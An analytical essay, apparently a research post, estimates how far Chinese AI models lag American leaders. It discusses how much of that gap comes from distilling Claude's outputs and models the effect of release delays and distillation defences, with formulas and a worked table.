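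There is less evidence from ordinary work. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, said that recent Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). American models keep an advantage on the most complex tasks. K3 beats Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score, but SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

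A follower can be close to the leader on most paid work but much further behind on the hardest tasks. A reasonable estimate of the lag is four to five months for general ability as measured by public tests, but six to ten months is more plausible for difficult or unfamiliar work.

### Why a lag does not measure distillation

Kimi K3's lag is not enough to determine whether Moonshot built it with Claude's answers or entirely through its own engineering. Measuring the effect of distillation would require knowing how good K3 would have been if Moonshot had had no access to American models, and nobody has built that version. The policy researcher Miles Brundage said in May 2026 that he knew of no good quantitative analysis of the question.

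Followers also improve by reading published research and paying less each year for the same computing work. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had cut by about 90% the cost of computing attention, the step in which a model works out how each piece of text relates to the rest. A lag can also stay steady without distillation. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the fairly stable gap between Chinese and American models to a fairly stable gap in compute.

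On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. scaling01 reads this as a possible sign of when large-scale distillation began. The ECI shows no such general pattern. Zhipu's score was rising by about 16 points a year and Moonshot's by 14, compared with 14 for OpenAI and at least 18 for Anthropic. Followers may have improved fastest on coding and agentic tasks because they distilled those skills, but they would also have focused their own reinforcement learning on them. Catching up may also be easier than leading because the leader has already shown what is possible.

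Experts have to rely on informed judgement rather than measurement. After K3's release, for example, Lambert concluded in Interconnects that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree".

Why a follower is catching up matters most if the leaders slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish a follower's homegrown abilities from those it gets from the US through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and help from American models. Suppose a follower is five points behind and gains 14 points a year. If the leaders stopped improving and the follower kept its pace, it would catch up in 4.3 months. If half its progress came from learning from each new American model, and that half disappeared, it would need 8.6 months to close the same five-point gap.

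### How researchers could separate the causes

Anthropic's tighter defences in autumn 2026 sharply reduced the reasoning that distillers could extract, so researchers could compare followers' progress before and after. They would need a second group of developers that had used Claude very little, because other conditions changed at the same time. The estimate would be

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

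where A is the yearly progress of the followers that distilled heavily, B is that of the others, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. Suppose the heavy distillers slow from 14 points a year to 10, and the others slow from 14 to 12. Losing access to Claude's reasoning then accounts for 2 points of the slowdown, and something that affected both groups, such as a chip shortage, accounts for the other 2.

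This would be difficult in practice because followers can keep training on answers they collected earlier, or switch to another teacher model. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The headline mentions both export controls and the distillation crackdown, and researchers would have to separate the effects of the two.

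The index is also imprecise for a single model. The 90% confidence interval for K3's early score ran from 153.9 to 158.2, a range equal to almost four months of progress at the frontier's usual rate. Detecting an effect of 2 points a year would take more than one release, and might take several years of releases.

Comparing skills could work sooner. If distillation matters a lot, followers should be closest to the leader in skills they copied heavily and further behind in skills they could not copy. Zhipu gave up on distilling Fable's hacking skills, and its GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, is still six to seven months behind in that skill. This fits the prediction, but Zhipu turned to other American models instead, and hacking may be harder to learn for other reasons. Researchers would also have to use private tests, because tuning a model to public coding benchmarks would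 look much the same as distilling coding skills.

The most direct test would still be to post-train one base model with and without answers from a leader's model, using equal effort and compute for both versions. A developer of fully open models could do this with a teacher model whose licence allows distillation, and publish the result.

### What a release delay adds

Suppose a leader finishes a model, keeps it internal for R months and then releases it. If a follower can learn only from the released model and needs C months to copy it, the follower's lag is

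L = R + C

If a leader delays releasing a model by two months and a follower takes four months after release to copy it, the lag is six months. Published lags are usually measured from the release date, so the published figure would be only four months. Estimating the private lead requires adding the leader's delay to the published lag and subtracting any time the follower held back its own finished model.

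Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos from 24 February 2026, about 3.5 months before the public got Fable 5, a similar model, on 9 June. In July, scaling01 projected from Moonshot's past progress that Moonshot would reach the level of the early Mythos model on 23 December, with a 90% range from early November to late February. The central date is 6.5 months after Fable 5's release and about ten months after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos.

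This example doesn't show that the delay caused 3.5 months of the lag. Moonshot was improving its own models throughout the spring, and the projection extends Moonshot's past trend. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in February, Moonshot might have reached the same level only a little sooner.

A better formula takes the follower's own work into account. Let W be the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader's level by itself, counted from when the leader got there. Once the leader releases the model, the follower can distil it, which makes the follower's remaining work go k times as fast. If the release comes before the follower has got there alone, the lag is

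L = R + (W − R) / k

The table compares the two formulas, using invented values of W = 10 and k = 2.

| Release delay | Lag if copying always takes 4 months | Lag if the follower also makes its own progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 10 months | 14 months | 10 months |

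The two formulas agree at a delay of two months, but for longer delays the simple sum overstates the benefit of waiting. In the second formula, each extra month of delay adds 1 − 1/k months to the lag, which is half a month here. After ten months the follower has reached the model's level on its own, and further delay adds nothing. If distillation barely helps, k is close to 1 and withholding a model hardly slows the follower. The value of withholding therefore depends on the unknown effect of distillation, which the lag figures can't measure.

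Defences against distillation lower k. If they reduce it from 2 to 1.6, the lag with a two-month delay rises from six months to seven. They also make further delay less useful, because each extra month then adds only about 0.4 months to the lag. A leader with good defences therefore has less reason to withhold its models to keep its lead.

Even while the leader withholds its best model, followers can get research advice from older public ones. If that advice speeds up all of a follower's work by 25%, the follower does 2.5 months' worth of work during the two-month delay, then finishes the remaining 7.5 months' worth in three months at 2.5 times its original pace. The lag is five months instead of six. A follower's own discoveries can shorten the lag even more. If the follower was already close and needed only three months by itself, a two-month delay would give a lag of 2.5 months.

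### When the sum fails

The calculation assumes that followers have only one leader to learn from. If another developer has an equally good model and releases it after a month, followers can start copying it then, however long the first developer waits. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era, so neither can delay followers much by withholding its own models.

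Theft can also make a lead shorter than the wait for release plus the time needed to copy the model, because a thief doesn't have to do either. A limited release to selected partners falls between withholding a model and releasing it publicly, because answers could leak through a partner's account before the public gets access.

Announcing a breakthrough can help followers even if the model is withheld. Epoch AI suggests that once one company has made a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put more effort into reproducing it. Rivals followed OpenAI's o1 quickly even though the company hid the model's full reasoning. To get the full benefit of withholding a model, a leader would also have to keep its results secret.

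The formula also covers only one level of ability. While the leader withholds a model, its researchers can use it to build the next one. The leader could then move further ahead even if followers match the withheld model on schedule. A follower with too few chips may also never fully copy a very large model, in which case four months would be far too low an estimate of its copying time.

### The evidence for stronger unreleased models

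The private lead may already be larger than public comparisons suggest. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger models internally, which employees fear are too unsafe to release. The report includes no scores, so outsiders can't use it to work out how many months ahead those models are.

The history of Mythos is better documented, since Anthropic disclosed the date its staff got access. Long gaps between training and release are not new. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate that Fable was released 114 days after Mythos's training ended, although they had to assume that the training ended in mid-February.

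In July, scaling01 argued that K3 seemed to have caught up largely because American developers were holding back their newest models, and guessed that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had already finished training. Both families have since been released. The releases show how misleading it can be to compare every follower's newest model with only some of the leaders' newest models, though they don't prove that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 were complete in July.

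Epoch AI acknowledges that its index covers only models with enough published results, and it expects unreleased models to make the true gap larger than its figures. Followers may hold unreleased models too, but they have less reason to delay a release, because they gain users and attention by closing the visible gap. They probably also spend less time on safety testing.

### What withholding costs

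Withholding a model most immediately costs its developer revenue. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue, or about $5.4 billion a month, since it made Claude Code generally available in May 2025. If a new model would raise that revenue by 10%, withholding it for two months would cost roughly $1.1 billion. The company would lose more if customers moved to a competitor in the meantime, but it could offset part of the loss by using the idle chips for research.

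A leader also can't easily make up the loss by selling its older models. Chinese models already do most routine engineering work acceptably for a fifth of the price, so a leader earns its premium mainly on the hardest tasks, and its best model is the hardest for customers to replace. The leader could sell a smaller model distilled from its best one, but followers could then learn from that model.

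Withholding a model also reduces outside scrutiny. Independent testers began publishing results for K3 within a day of its announcement, and researchers found Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable within hours of its release. Outsiders can test an internal model only if the company invites them, and the company can then redact what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment.

Withholding a model also prevents the public from using it, which matters especially for computer security. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A stronger model could help defenders who have access to it find and repair such flaws first. Giving selected organisations early access, as Anthropic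 did with Mythos, helps those organisations, but small software projects that aren't selected have to wait for the public release or use the same open-weight models as the attackers.
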